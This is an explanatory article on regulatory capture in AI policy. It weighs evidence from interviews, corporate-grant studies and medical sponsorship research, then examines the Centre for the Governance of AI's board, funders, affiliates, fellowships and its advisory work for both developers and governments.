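# Regulatory capture and the ties between AI safety think tanks and frontier AI developers

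## What regulatory capture is and how a think tank could carry it

Regulatory capture is industry influence that produces rules, or an absence of rules, that serve private interests against the public interest. Economists developed the idea to describe older industries, and it is now a common charge in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments that write rules for them take advice from safety think tanks, which are non-profit or university centres, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that research severe risks from AI and advise on policy. Many of these centres share staff, board members, funders or policy positions with the developers. Critics say this overlap lets companies quietly shape the rules that would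 bind them. Defenders say that few other people know enough about the technology to advise anyone, and that gaining this knowledge involves some contact with the companies.

### From Stigler to a two-part definition

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971. Though governments usually present regulation as protection for the public, he argued that industries often want it for themselves, because a rule can keep newcomers out and prices up. An established firm wins over the regulator, the regulator imposes a costly requirement, such as a licence, on would-be entrants, and the firm keeps its market.

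Later scholars widened the idea to cover rules that are too weak. The blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers. The companies the agency regulated benefited from lax inspection, and federal investigators found that it had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from them.

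The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom the law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, has a still wider definition that counts any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a charity that wins a safety rule has captured the government, which makes the term useless for telling good influence from bad. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, in which a policy outcome must go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes good laws that companies persuaded a government to pass. It also excludes any law that companies did not influence, even if the law is bad or companies profit from it.

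The weak point of this definition is "the public interest". The same researchers asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals, including harm prevention, innovation and legal certainty. Experts named harm prevention in 15 of 17 interviews but agreed on little else. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a company's influence and still disagree about whether capture occurred.

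### What the interviews found

Wei, a fellow at the research institute RAND, conducted the 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at advocacy groups and think tanks. Most were American, a few were from Europe, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei promised them anonymity, showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

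| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet and brief policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers or think tanks, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for technical experts and executives | 7 |
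| Media capture | Influence journalists or their outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, officials or their staff | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stall committees or enforcement | 1 |
| Information overload | Swamp officials with submissions | 1 |

Interviewees raised five more channels in three to six interviews each: the "revolving door" of jobs between industry and government, personal networks, group identity, public relations, and the capture of private bodies such as auditors. These counts of mentions, from people who had a list in front of them, are a fair guide to what informed observers worried about but weak evidence of how much any channel affected policy. Eight of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, who were in effect judging a channel that might involve their own organizations.

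Most of the experts feared that capture would bring weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular firms, duties shifted from developers onto the businesses that use their models, and attempts to raise the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act (the amount of training computation above which extra rules apply to a model). Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that AI companies had not yet turned their products into a business, which was a stronger argument in early 2024 than it is now.

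Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their study as evidence that it was. No government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was little to capture except the drafting of such rules.

### How a company's preferences could pass through a think tank

Companies can approach regulators directly, and mostly do. A think tank offers them a useful second route because officials discount what a company says about its own regulation, but may not discount the same proposal from a charity. Wei and colleagues class this as indirect capture and cite a large corporate donation to a think tank as an example. To count as capture, the think tank must then influence policy and the policy must be a bad one, which accusers tend to overlook. Their findings on think tanks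 are little more than a remark by three interviewees that what happens in universities could happen there too, but the same mechanisms apply to think tanks easily enough.

A think tank could carry capture through its funding. A company, or a person whose fortune is in its shares, might give money to a think tank, which comes to depend on it to pay salaries. The think tank's managers then start to choose projects, hires and wording with the next grant in mind, perhaps without the donor asking. An official with little time and no technical staff reads the resulting report as independent advice and puts part of it into a rule. Any of these steps may fail to happen, and there is better evidence from other industries than from AI on how often they all do. Funding can also influence policy without changing anyone's judgement. One former congressional staffer told Wei that companies support people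 whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs". Researchers keep the same opinions, but the ones a company likes can hire more staff and appear at more hearings.

A think tank researcher who used to work for a developer, or hopes to, may later advise a government or join one on secondment, a temporary posting from one employer to another. That person brings a sense of which rules are workable, former colleagues to call with questions, and the standing of someone who has seen the industry from inside. Scholars call the result cultural capture, meaning influence through shared background, status and friendship instead of payment. An AI ethics researcher among the interviewees recalled asking a circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had a DeepMind affiliation, and finding that a large percentage had.

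Such people often do know the subject, which makes the problem difficult. The former staffer described a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company, and a listener without their expertise had no good way to separate the two.

A think tank can come to share a developer's positions without any payment or anyone changing jobs. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, its written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Think-tank researchers study the document because it is the most detailed one available, and recommend that the law require something similar. A regulator that needs a draft adopts the recommendation, and the law then requires the company to do what it was already doing. Several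 of Wei's interviewees worried about this kind of agenda-setting, and named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

This third route is the easiest to allege and the hardest to prove. The think tank and the company may have looked at the same danger and reached the same conclusion, or the company may have got the idea from the think tank. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

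### Three readings of the same ties

**Safety rules keep out smaller rivals.** This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and according to Wei and colleagues it is what most people in AI debates mean by capture. People who hold this view often borrow a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 described the politics of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them by selling alcohol illegally while the shops were shut. The Baptists supplied the public argument and didn't even need to know about the bootleggers. R Street, an American free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The large developers are then the bootleggers, and a licence or compulsory audit is the Sunday closing law, because a rich company can absorb a fixed cost that would put a start-up out of business.

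Exempting small firms through a compute threshold may solve this only temporarily. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the frontier keeps moving, so a threshold set for today's largest models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

The fullest academic case for worry is Thomas Metcalf's 2025 paper *AI safety and regulatory capture*. According to the abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. The paper also describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would be likely to create, and criticises a few proposals for preventing them. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Metcalf for three features that expose the field to capture: the technology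 changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These features are reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened in any given case. A charge of capture also requires the rules to be bad, and a requirement that burdens start-ups may be justified if it prevents a disaster.

**Ties to developers make safety bodies ask for too little, or for the wrong things.** People who hold this view expect captured bodies to ask for voluntary codes or a long wait for more evidence. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) claims that industry can capture think tanks, and that their reports therefore lean towards soft regulation. However, the paper is about European policy on AI's environmental impact, and it asserts this link without measuring it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025)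 reports that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies. This is good evidence of undisclosed conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show whether the five changed what the other twelve wrote.

The complaint about "the wrong things" concerns attention. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate initiatives and technical research set the priorities of AI safety, so harms such as addiction and the loss of skills get overlooked. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge argue that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. On this view, a think tank that works on catastrophic risk can serve developers even while criticising them, because officials who spend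 time on future models have less time for products already on sale. This view rests on the assumptions that officials have a fixed amount of attention and that catastrophic risks are less pressing than the harms they displace. Safety researchers would be quickest to dispute the second assumption.

The broadest attempt to document corporate influence on AI rules is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Trinity College Dublin. It classifies 27 patterns of capture, including lobbying, the revolving door, research funding and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without acting like one. The paper applied this classification to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common patterns were attempts to shape public debate, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and attempts to evade existing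 law or interpret it in strained ways.

This is a useful catalogue of what to look for but a weak measurement, and Birhane and colleagues say they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs or what causes it. Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing stories about capture. The other 75 came from one news agency, Reuters, and clustered around three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The choice of articles greatly affected the results, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. The patterns were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article separately, and before they discussed their differences they had chosen exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. An instance also does not require a bad outcome, or any outcome, so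 many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under the two-part definition.

**Safety bodies supply scarce expertise and influence the companies.** On this account, the overlap exists because the field is small. Governments need people who understand frontier models, and nearly everyone who does has worked for a developer, collaborated with one or studied alongside its staff. A regulator that refused to hear from them would depend more on the companies' lobbyists. This account also holds that safety bodies worked out what careful development would require and persuaded companies to do it, so a shared position shows that the think tank succeeded.

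Some evidence supports the first half. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal consultations and proposals about AI. At equal length, comments from civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many sources as comments from businesses. This is consistent with outside bodies bringing evidence that companies leave out, but the category includes every kind of advocacy group, and citation counts don't measure quality. Trade associations, which represent the same businesses, also cited far more sources than the businesses did, so industry has other ways to submit evidence. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for more than half of all citations to a commenter's own work, and 13 of them were civil society groups, more than any other type.

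There is much less evidence for the second half, about the direction of influence. Wei and colleagues studied only harmful influence by companies, so their results are not evidence for or against it. A developer that adopts a think tank's proposal may have been persuaded by it, or may have chosen it from many proposals because it was the least burdensome.

Critics accuse safety bodies of wanting too much regulation or too little, and both criticisms can be true of a single rule. The former congressional staffer told Wei, for example, that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

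### Three tests for a case

With a think tank in the middle of the chain, the two-part definition turns into three tests.

A think tank can carry regulatory capture only if it has a tie to a company through which influence could pass, such as a grant, a shared employee, a board seat or privileged access to the company's models. Public records often show whether such a tie exists, and many accusations of capture offer no evidence beyond it.

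The think tank's position must also have changed because of the tie. Good evidence would be a recommendation that softened after a grant arrived, testimony from someone present when the decision was made, or a consistent difference from similar think tanks that lack the tie. Agreement with a company is not enough. Money that only enlarges a think tank that already held the view changes what regulators hear without changing anyone's position, so it meets the test at most in part.

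Finally, the outcome, which may be a rule, a gap in a rule or a failure to enforce one, has to serve the developer against the public interest. Judging this requires an explicit view of what the public interest is. Someone worried about competition will look for rules that burden small firms without improving safety, while someone worried about weak rules will look for missing protections. On either view, a rule that a developer opposed and still has to pay to comply with would be a poor example of capture, even if many of the developer's former employees helped draft it.

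## What studies of other industries show about donated money

It is hard to show that a grant changed a think tank's position, because nobody can see what the think tank would have written without the money. Researchers in other fields have partly overcome this problem by comparing thousands of cases, or by comparing the same organisation before and after a gift. The best such study of advice to regulators, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), matched grants from corporate foundations to the comments that companies and non-profits sent to US federal agencies between 2003 and 2016.

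### Corporate grants and comments on federal rules

A US agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. The comments are public, as are the tax forms on which charitable foundations list their grants above $5,000. Bertrand and colleagues began with 1,397 large American companies, 532 of which had a foundation, and linked the foundations' grants to some 11,000 non-profits that had commented on at least one rule. An official reading a comment could not easily have found out whether a company's foundation had given money to the non-profit that wrote it.

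The economists first looked at whether a donor and its grantee comment on the same rules. A drug company's foundation tends to support health charities, and the company and the charity would both comment on health rules without any grant, so they compared each pair with itself in other years. A pair was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule when there had been a grant that year or the year before, a rise from roughly 18 to 31 in every 10,000 possible pairings. The increase was still 46 per cent after they allowed for years in which a particular company or non-profit was unusually active. In that strictest comparison, grants made the year after a comment showed no such link, which counts against the idea that companies were rewarding non-profits for commenting.

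The economists then compared what the comments said. They used latent semantic analysis, which turns each document into a list of numbers summarising its vocabulary, with extra weight on words that few documents contain. Comparing two lists shows how similar the documents are. Comments from recent grantees were more similar to the donor's comment than other non-profits' comments on the same rule were, by 4.7 per cent of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Comparing each pair of organisations with itself over time gave 6.1 per cent, but that estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold.

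These effects are small. If the similarity scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 6.1 per cent would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This average could come from many grants that each change a comment slightly, or from a few that each change a comment completely while the rest have no effect.

Two groups can use similar vocabulary to argue opposite sides, so Bertrand and colleagues scored each comment by its share of negative words. Recent grantees differed from their donors in tone about as much as other non-profits did. This makes it unlikely that companies were funding their opponents, but it doesn't show that grantees moved to their donors' side.

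Finally, the economists compared companies' comments with the discussion of comments that an agency publishes alongside its final rule. When a recent grantee had commented on the same rule as its donor, this discussion was closer to the donor's comment than to other companies' comments on that rule, by 16 per cent of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters also named the donor about 33 per cent more often. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency made almost no difference to these figures.

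However, agencies often cite comments that they reject, because a record of having considered them helps in court. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. *Hall of Mirrors* is therefore good evidence that companies whose grantees comment get more attention, but much weaker evidence that they get the rules they want.

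### Buying a position or funding an ally

Bertrand and colleagues give two explanations for these patterns. In "comments-for-sale", non-profits change what they write in return for money. In "comments facilitation", a company finds a non-profit that already agrees with it on an upcoming rule and pays for it to comment.

The statistics can't fully separate the two versions, because the grants were not made at random. For the second version to fit the timing, the company would have to give just when a charity's views were closer to its own than usual. That is plausible for companies with full-time staff in Washington who follow upcoming rules. The economists call their evidence "circumstantial" and add that even the milder version can mislead a regulator who does not know about the grant and counts the two comments as independent.

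Some individual cases provide better evidence of a bargain. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. According to press reports summarised by Bertrand and colleagues, donations doubled in 2014, when the utility was pressing state regulators to weaken energy-efficiency goals. That year the conference filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The regulators cited those comments and cut the goals by 90 per cent. The organisation's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. Anyone who thinks the weaker goals were bad for the public can reasonably call this capture, since there is testimony that the money determined the conference's position and the company got the outcome it wanted.

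A leaked 1994 budget from the Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of most grants. One grant gave $12,500 to Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, which the budget credited with influencing clean-air legislation and pointing out the safety risks of strict fuel-economy standards. The grant looks more like facilitation than persuasion, since the centre was already saying things that suited Mobil and the budget gives no sign that the money was meant to change them.

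These cases came to light through leaks, lawsuits and journalism, so they are a poor guide to how common such bargains are. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Most corporate charity therefore had no detectable political purpose, but the political part was still 2.5 times what companies gave through political action committees, which they can legally use to make campaign donations.

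### Sponsored research in medicine

Medicine has a much longer record of measuring how sponsors affect research. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, and earlier reviews had reached the same or similar results.

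Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. There was too little evidence to tell whether sponsored studies differed in their findings on harmful side effects.

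The sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of the standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that these checks miss whatever produces the bias. For example, a company can test its drug against a weak alternative in an otherwise flawless trial. A think tank's report could likewise be accurate throughout while its choice of question reflects its funder's interests.

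Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their own results (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). For example, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, showed larger benefits when they had no company money. Yet 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies had conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. With so few studies, that gap could be due to chance, but its direction fits Cochrane's finding. The mismatch between results and conclusions is probably the more relevant result for policy research, since moving from findings to recommendations leaves even more room for judgement than interpreting a trial.

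More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 prominent industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Bias need not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to pay in full for trials of their most promising products.

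### Technology companies and the evidence on AI

Early studies of AI mostly counted researchers' ties to companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the public CVs and web pages of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among faculty whose funding they could establish, 52 per cent had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Among those who had published on AI ethics, the share was 58 per cent, or 97 per cent (32 of 33 people) counting graduate funding and past jobs.

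The 97 per cent figure excludes another 16 ethics researchers who had published too little about their finances to classify, and a single internship years earlier was enough to count as a tie. Abdalla and Abdalla did not measure whether the money changed anyone's research, and they say they are not questioning individual researchers' integrity. Their data stop in April 2020, before most of today's safety think tanks had much contact with governments, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

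In their citation study, published in November 2026, Tran and colleagues examined the sources cited in comments to regulators. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. They then sorted about 26,500 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter at equal comment length.

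| Commenter | All citations, relative to businesses | Research articles, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less in the comments than every other type of organisation and relied mostly on websites. This gives little support to the common fear that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ clearly between types of commenter. When businesses cited their own research, though, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, compared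 with 39 per cent for universities. That comparison was exploratory and rests on only 117 business citations.

Companies can also make their case in meetings, in testimony and through the press, so a thin written comment doesn't show that a company has little influence. The study also did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether regulators acted on them. Its title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker. Tran and colleagues apply the term to civil society groups because those groups cite many kinds of source. This seems generous, since a group can cite many kinds of source to support a single policy it had already chosen.

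More importantly for think tanks, the study did not record who funds the commenters. Its table would list a charity that depends on a developer's money as civil society and count the charity's citations as evidence from outside industry. Bertrand and colleagues fear that regulators are making the same mistake.

### How far these results apply to AI safety think tanks

Most AI safety think tanks refuse grants from the companies they study and rely largely on foundations for money. Some of those foundations' donors may hold shares in the companies, as the founders of Good Ventures have held shares in Anthropic. None of the studies above measured that kind of tie. *Hall of Mirrors* left out executives' personal gifts because the economists could not trace them, and it did not look at donations from outside investors.

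There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect when the link to a company is a donor's shares. A company's foundation almost certainly knows what the company wants from a rule. A donor's shares can influence a think tank only if the donor cares about their value when giving money away, the staff of the donor's foundation act on that concern, and the think tank notices. Bertrand and colleagues also found signs that grants do less to increase participation in consultations among research and policy organisations than among other non-profits, though they describe those results as marginally significant at best.

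Other features of AI could make the link between grants and comments stronger. It was stronger in industries that a few companies dominate and on rules that attracted many comments, and frontier AI fits both descriptions. Think tanks may also depend more on their donors than national charities do. A think tank that gets most of its budget from one foundation would have to dismiss staff if it lost that funding, while a national charity can survive losing one company's grant.

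Facilitation seems the more likely of the two mechanisms here. A foundation whose donors believe that advanced AI is dangerous will fund people who agree, and would probably do so even if the donors owned no shares. The grants could still greatly change which views regulators hear. To attribute that change to the shares, a critic would need to find issues on which the donors' beliefs and financial interests diverge, and show that grantees took the positions that served the financial interests. Matching Tran and colleagues' comments to grant records would be a start, although with so few safety think tanks, an effect as small as the one in *Hall of Mirrors* would be very hard to detect.

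## GovAI's people, money and advisory work

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, has its main office in London. It advises governments and AI companies on managing the risks of advanced AI, and it trains people who go on to work for both. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, is now a senior director at Google DeepMind.

### From a Yale research group to an independent non-profit

GovAI says it grew out of a research group on the global politics of AI that started at Yale in 2016 and a programme that followed at Oxford in 2017. Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the centre in 2018. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects.

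GovAI left Oxford in 2021 after DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford said that Dafoe could not hold both posts and that GovAI could remain an Oxford centre only if he did. In its announcement, GovAI said that it had already been considering becoming a non-profit, which would involve less administration, and that most of its members worked outside Oxford. The announcement does not explain Oxford's refusal, which may have had more to do with employment rules than with conflicts of interest.

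The original plan was for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader. By the time GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, was acting director and Dafoe was president. As president, Dafoe advised the organisation and collaborated on research while also running DeepMind's team for long-term AI strategy and governance.

Dafoe also chaired the advisory board. GovAI did not yet have its own legal status, so final authority lay with Effective Ventures, a charity that handled its accounts and paperwork. But GovAI's *Conflict of interest* page describes a commitment to follow the advisory board's non-binding recommendations.

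This arrangement ended in 2024, when GovAI set up its own American non-profit with a British subsidiary. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the advisory board became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe left the board. For most of GovAI's first three years outside Oxford, a manager at a frontier developer had chaired the advisory board, whose advice GovAI had promised to take.

### The board and the affiliates

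Three of the five advisory board members at the relaunch had roles at AI developers. They were Dafoe and two directors of OpenAI, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became GovAI's largest funder, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. GovAI had said in 2021 that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. Whether it achieved this depends on whether a seat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent counts as an industry role.

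The board looks quite different now. GovAI's *Team* page listed four directors in November 2026:

- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University;
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur;
- Helen Toner, the interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University;
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge.

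None of them works for a frontier developer. In November 2023, McCauley and Toner were among the OpenAI directors who voted to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and both lost their board seats. Since then, it seems unlikely that either would act on OpenAI's behalf, though the episode is weaker evidence about their attitude to OpenAI's competitors.

Google DeepMind is now connected to GovAI mainly through GovAI's affiliates, who are outside experts loosely attached to the organisation. GovAI lists 26 of them, including two "adjunct fellows", and four work at Google DeepMind. They are Dafoe, who is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance; Joslyn Barnhart, who was GovAI's applied research lead at the relaunch; William Isaac, who heads ethics research at the company; and Andrew Trask. GovAI lists no affiliate as currently working at OpenAI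 or Anthropic, although Jade Leung, now an adviser to the British prime minister, used to work at OpenAI.

Affiliates have no formal say in what GovAI does. In 2021 it expected most of its collaborators to be paid elsewhere and not to be closely managed by GovAI. Four people out of 26 is also a modest share for a field this small. Still, the list includes GovAI's founder and one of its former research leads, who work on policy or research for a company that GovAI's recommendations would affect. Cultural capture could happen through this kind of tie.

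Staff have also moved to Anthropic. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) records that Anne le Roux, who had helped to set up the non-profit, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, and that Emma Bluemke, who managed research and built up the fellowships, later joined the company. Neither had mainly written policy recommendations at GovAI. Jonas Freund, whose work is closer to policy, leads the team that studies companies' risk management and was once an intern in Google DeepMind's public policy team. He has also advised the British government on AI regulation.

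### Money and fellowships

GovAI has grown quickly. The figures below come from its annual reports, and the staff numbers include people in one-year visiting posts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Three-month fellows | 24 | 36 | 81 (or 74) |
| Fellowship applications | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

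GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names three institutional funders for that year: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Smaller donors gave through two online platforms. About 60 per cent of the spending went on staff, including fellows, and 20 per cent on offices and equipment, partly because GovAI was fitting out new premises in London.

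None of the named funders is a company, so any financial link to developers runs through donors' shares in those developers. The strength of that link depends on how much GovAI relies on a particular donor. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page puts Open Philanthropy's grants at nearly $3 million by July 2022, about four-fifths of the total from the three funders it lists. In spring 2024 GovAI was about to secure a commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its costs for two years. The 2025 report does not give amounts for each funder, so it is unclear how far this dependence has eased. GovAI has called for a wider range of donors in successive annual reports.

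GovAI also shares people with its funders. Cotra sat on the advisory board until 2024 while working for Open Philanthropy, and Michael Aird, who directs Longview's AI programme, is an affiliate. Some fellows now do practical projects instead of research, and GovAI says past projects have included some submitted by Coefficient Giving and Longview. These arrangements would help GovAI's staff know what their funders want without being told, though none of them involves a company.

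The fellowships are GovAI's largest training programme. Fellows spend three months on a supervised project, attend seminars and meet people who already work in the field. In 2025 GovAI ran two groups in London and, for the first time, one in Washington. The annual report gives the number of participants as 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training, without explaining the difference. The second figure is probably more accurate, because the report also describes a 125 per cent increase on 2024, when there were 36 fellows, and that gives 81.

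On either figure, GovAI took fewer than one applicant in 200. A programme this selective has considerable influence over who gets a start in AI policy. In a survey of past fellows that GovAI reported in 2024, respondents estimated that the programme had advanced their careers by a year on average. GovAI concluded that a large part of the benefit came from the contacts fellows made.

Fellows from 2025 went on to the UK's AI Security Institute, to think tanks including the Foundation for American Innovation, and to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers set up. Visiting scholars, who stay for a year, went on to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) and Microsoft. About 60 per cent of past fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

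A fellow who hopes to be at Google DeepMind within a year has a reason to choose a project its managers would like. Fellows who hope to join the AI Security Institute have a similar reason to please it, though, and some fellows have gone to organisations critical of both. GovAI's report for 2023 mentions one who joined the AI Now Institute, a persistent critic of large technology companies. A count of alumni by employer would be the most useful evidence here. The annual reports name destinations without numbers, so readers cannot tell whether a few fellows go to industry or a third of them do. GovAI says it has now built a comprehensive database of its alumni's careers, from which it could publish the totals.

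### A reader's request to rule out company money

The best-documented challenge to GovAI on these matters came from a member of the public. Under the 2021 announcement, which GovAI had posted on a forum for the effective altruism movement, a reader asked whether it would go on studying the regulation of AI companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns DeepMind, and regulation could affect its share price. The reader therefore saw a severe conflict of interest in anything that GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation while a DeepMind employee helped to lead it. The reader quoted GovAI's own research agenda, which asked what tools a state could use to exert control over AI companies, and wanted to know how Dafoe's job would affect work on that question. (The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, but kept the main argument.)

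GovAI replied that it would continue to work on regulation and had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest. It expected people with a clear conflict to recuse themselves from the relevant decisions, such as those about a published ranking of how responsibly AI companies behaved. It also described most of its policy work up to then as cautious, and said it had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation".

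After the relaunch, GovAI posted a link to its new principles and invited comments, particularly from this reader. In them, GovAI said it did not "currently" accept money from private companies. The reader asked for a policy against accepting such money in future too, because the possibility of a later grant could influence an organisation today. The reader also suggested that every board member should have to approve money from outside the effective altruism movement, since a tempting sum could bias GovAI's judgement about which donations were safe.

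GovAI did not answer that request in the thread. The version of its conflict-of-interest page online in May 2026 still included the word "currently" and said that GovAI would refuse any donation it believed might compromise its independence. GovAI seems to have avoided company money, since none of the funders named in its annual reports is a frontier developer. But it has never made the promise the reader wanted, and the reader's reasoning was sound. If GovAI never intends to take the money, it would lose little by ruling it out permanently, and outsiders would have one less reason to wonder about its independence.

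### Advising companies and governments in the same year

GovAI's access to companies may matter more than their money. GovAI calls 2025 its most active year for working with decision-makers, and it counts frontier AI companies among them. One focus that year was the companies' safety frameworks. GovAI researchers gave feedback on the frameworks, published studies of how to design them and spoke to policymakers who were trying to understand them.

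In the same year, GovAI advised governments on rules for those companies. In Britain, its staff provided analysis on regulating frontier AI. In Brussels, they gave expert opinions on the scope of the EU's AI Act, and Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in drafting the Act's code of practice. Its American work dealt mostly with exports, data centres and the effects of AI on jobs, which are less closely related to the companies' safety practices.

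GovAI does this openly. Where no law exists yet, persuading a company to improve its own policy may be the only way to get a safeguard.

GovAI may end up assessing its own suggestions. For example, it might advise a developer on how to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, and an official might later ask it whether the industry's methods are good enough to write into law. If the developer had taken the advice, GovAI's researchers would have a stake in saying yes. They also have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which could stop asking for their views. GovAI's plans for 2026 continue this dual role, including research on how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU.

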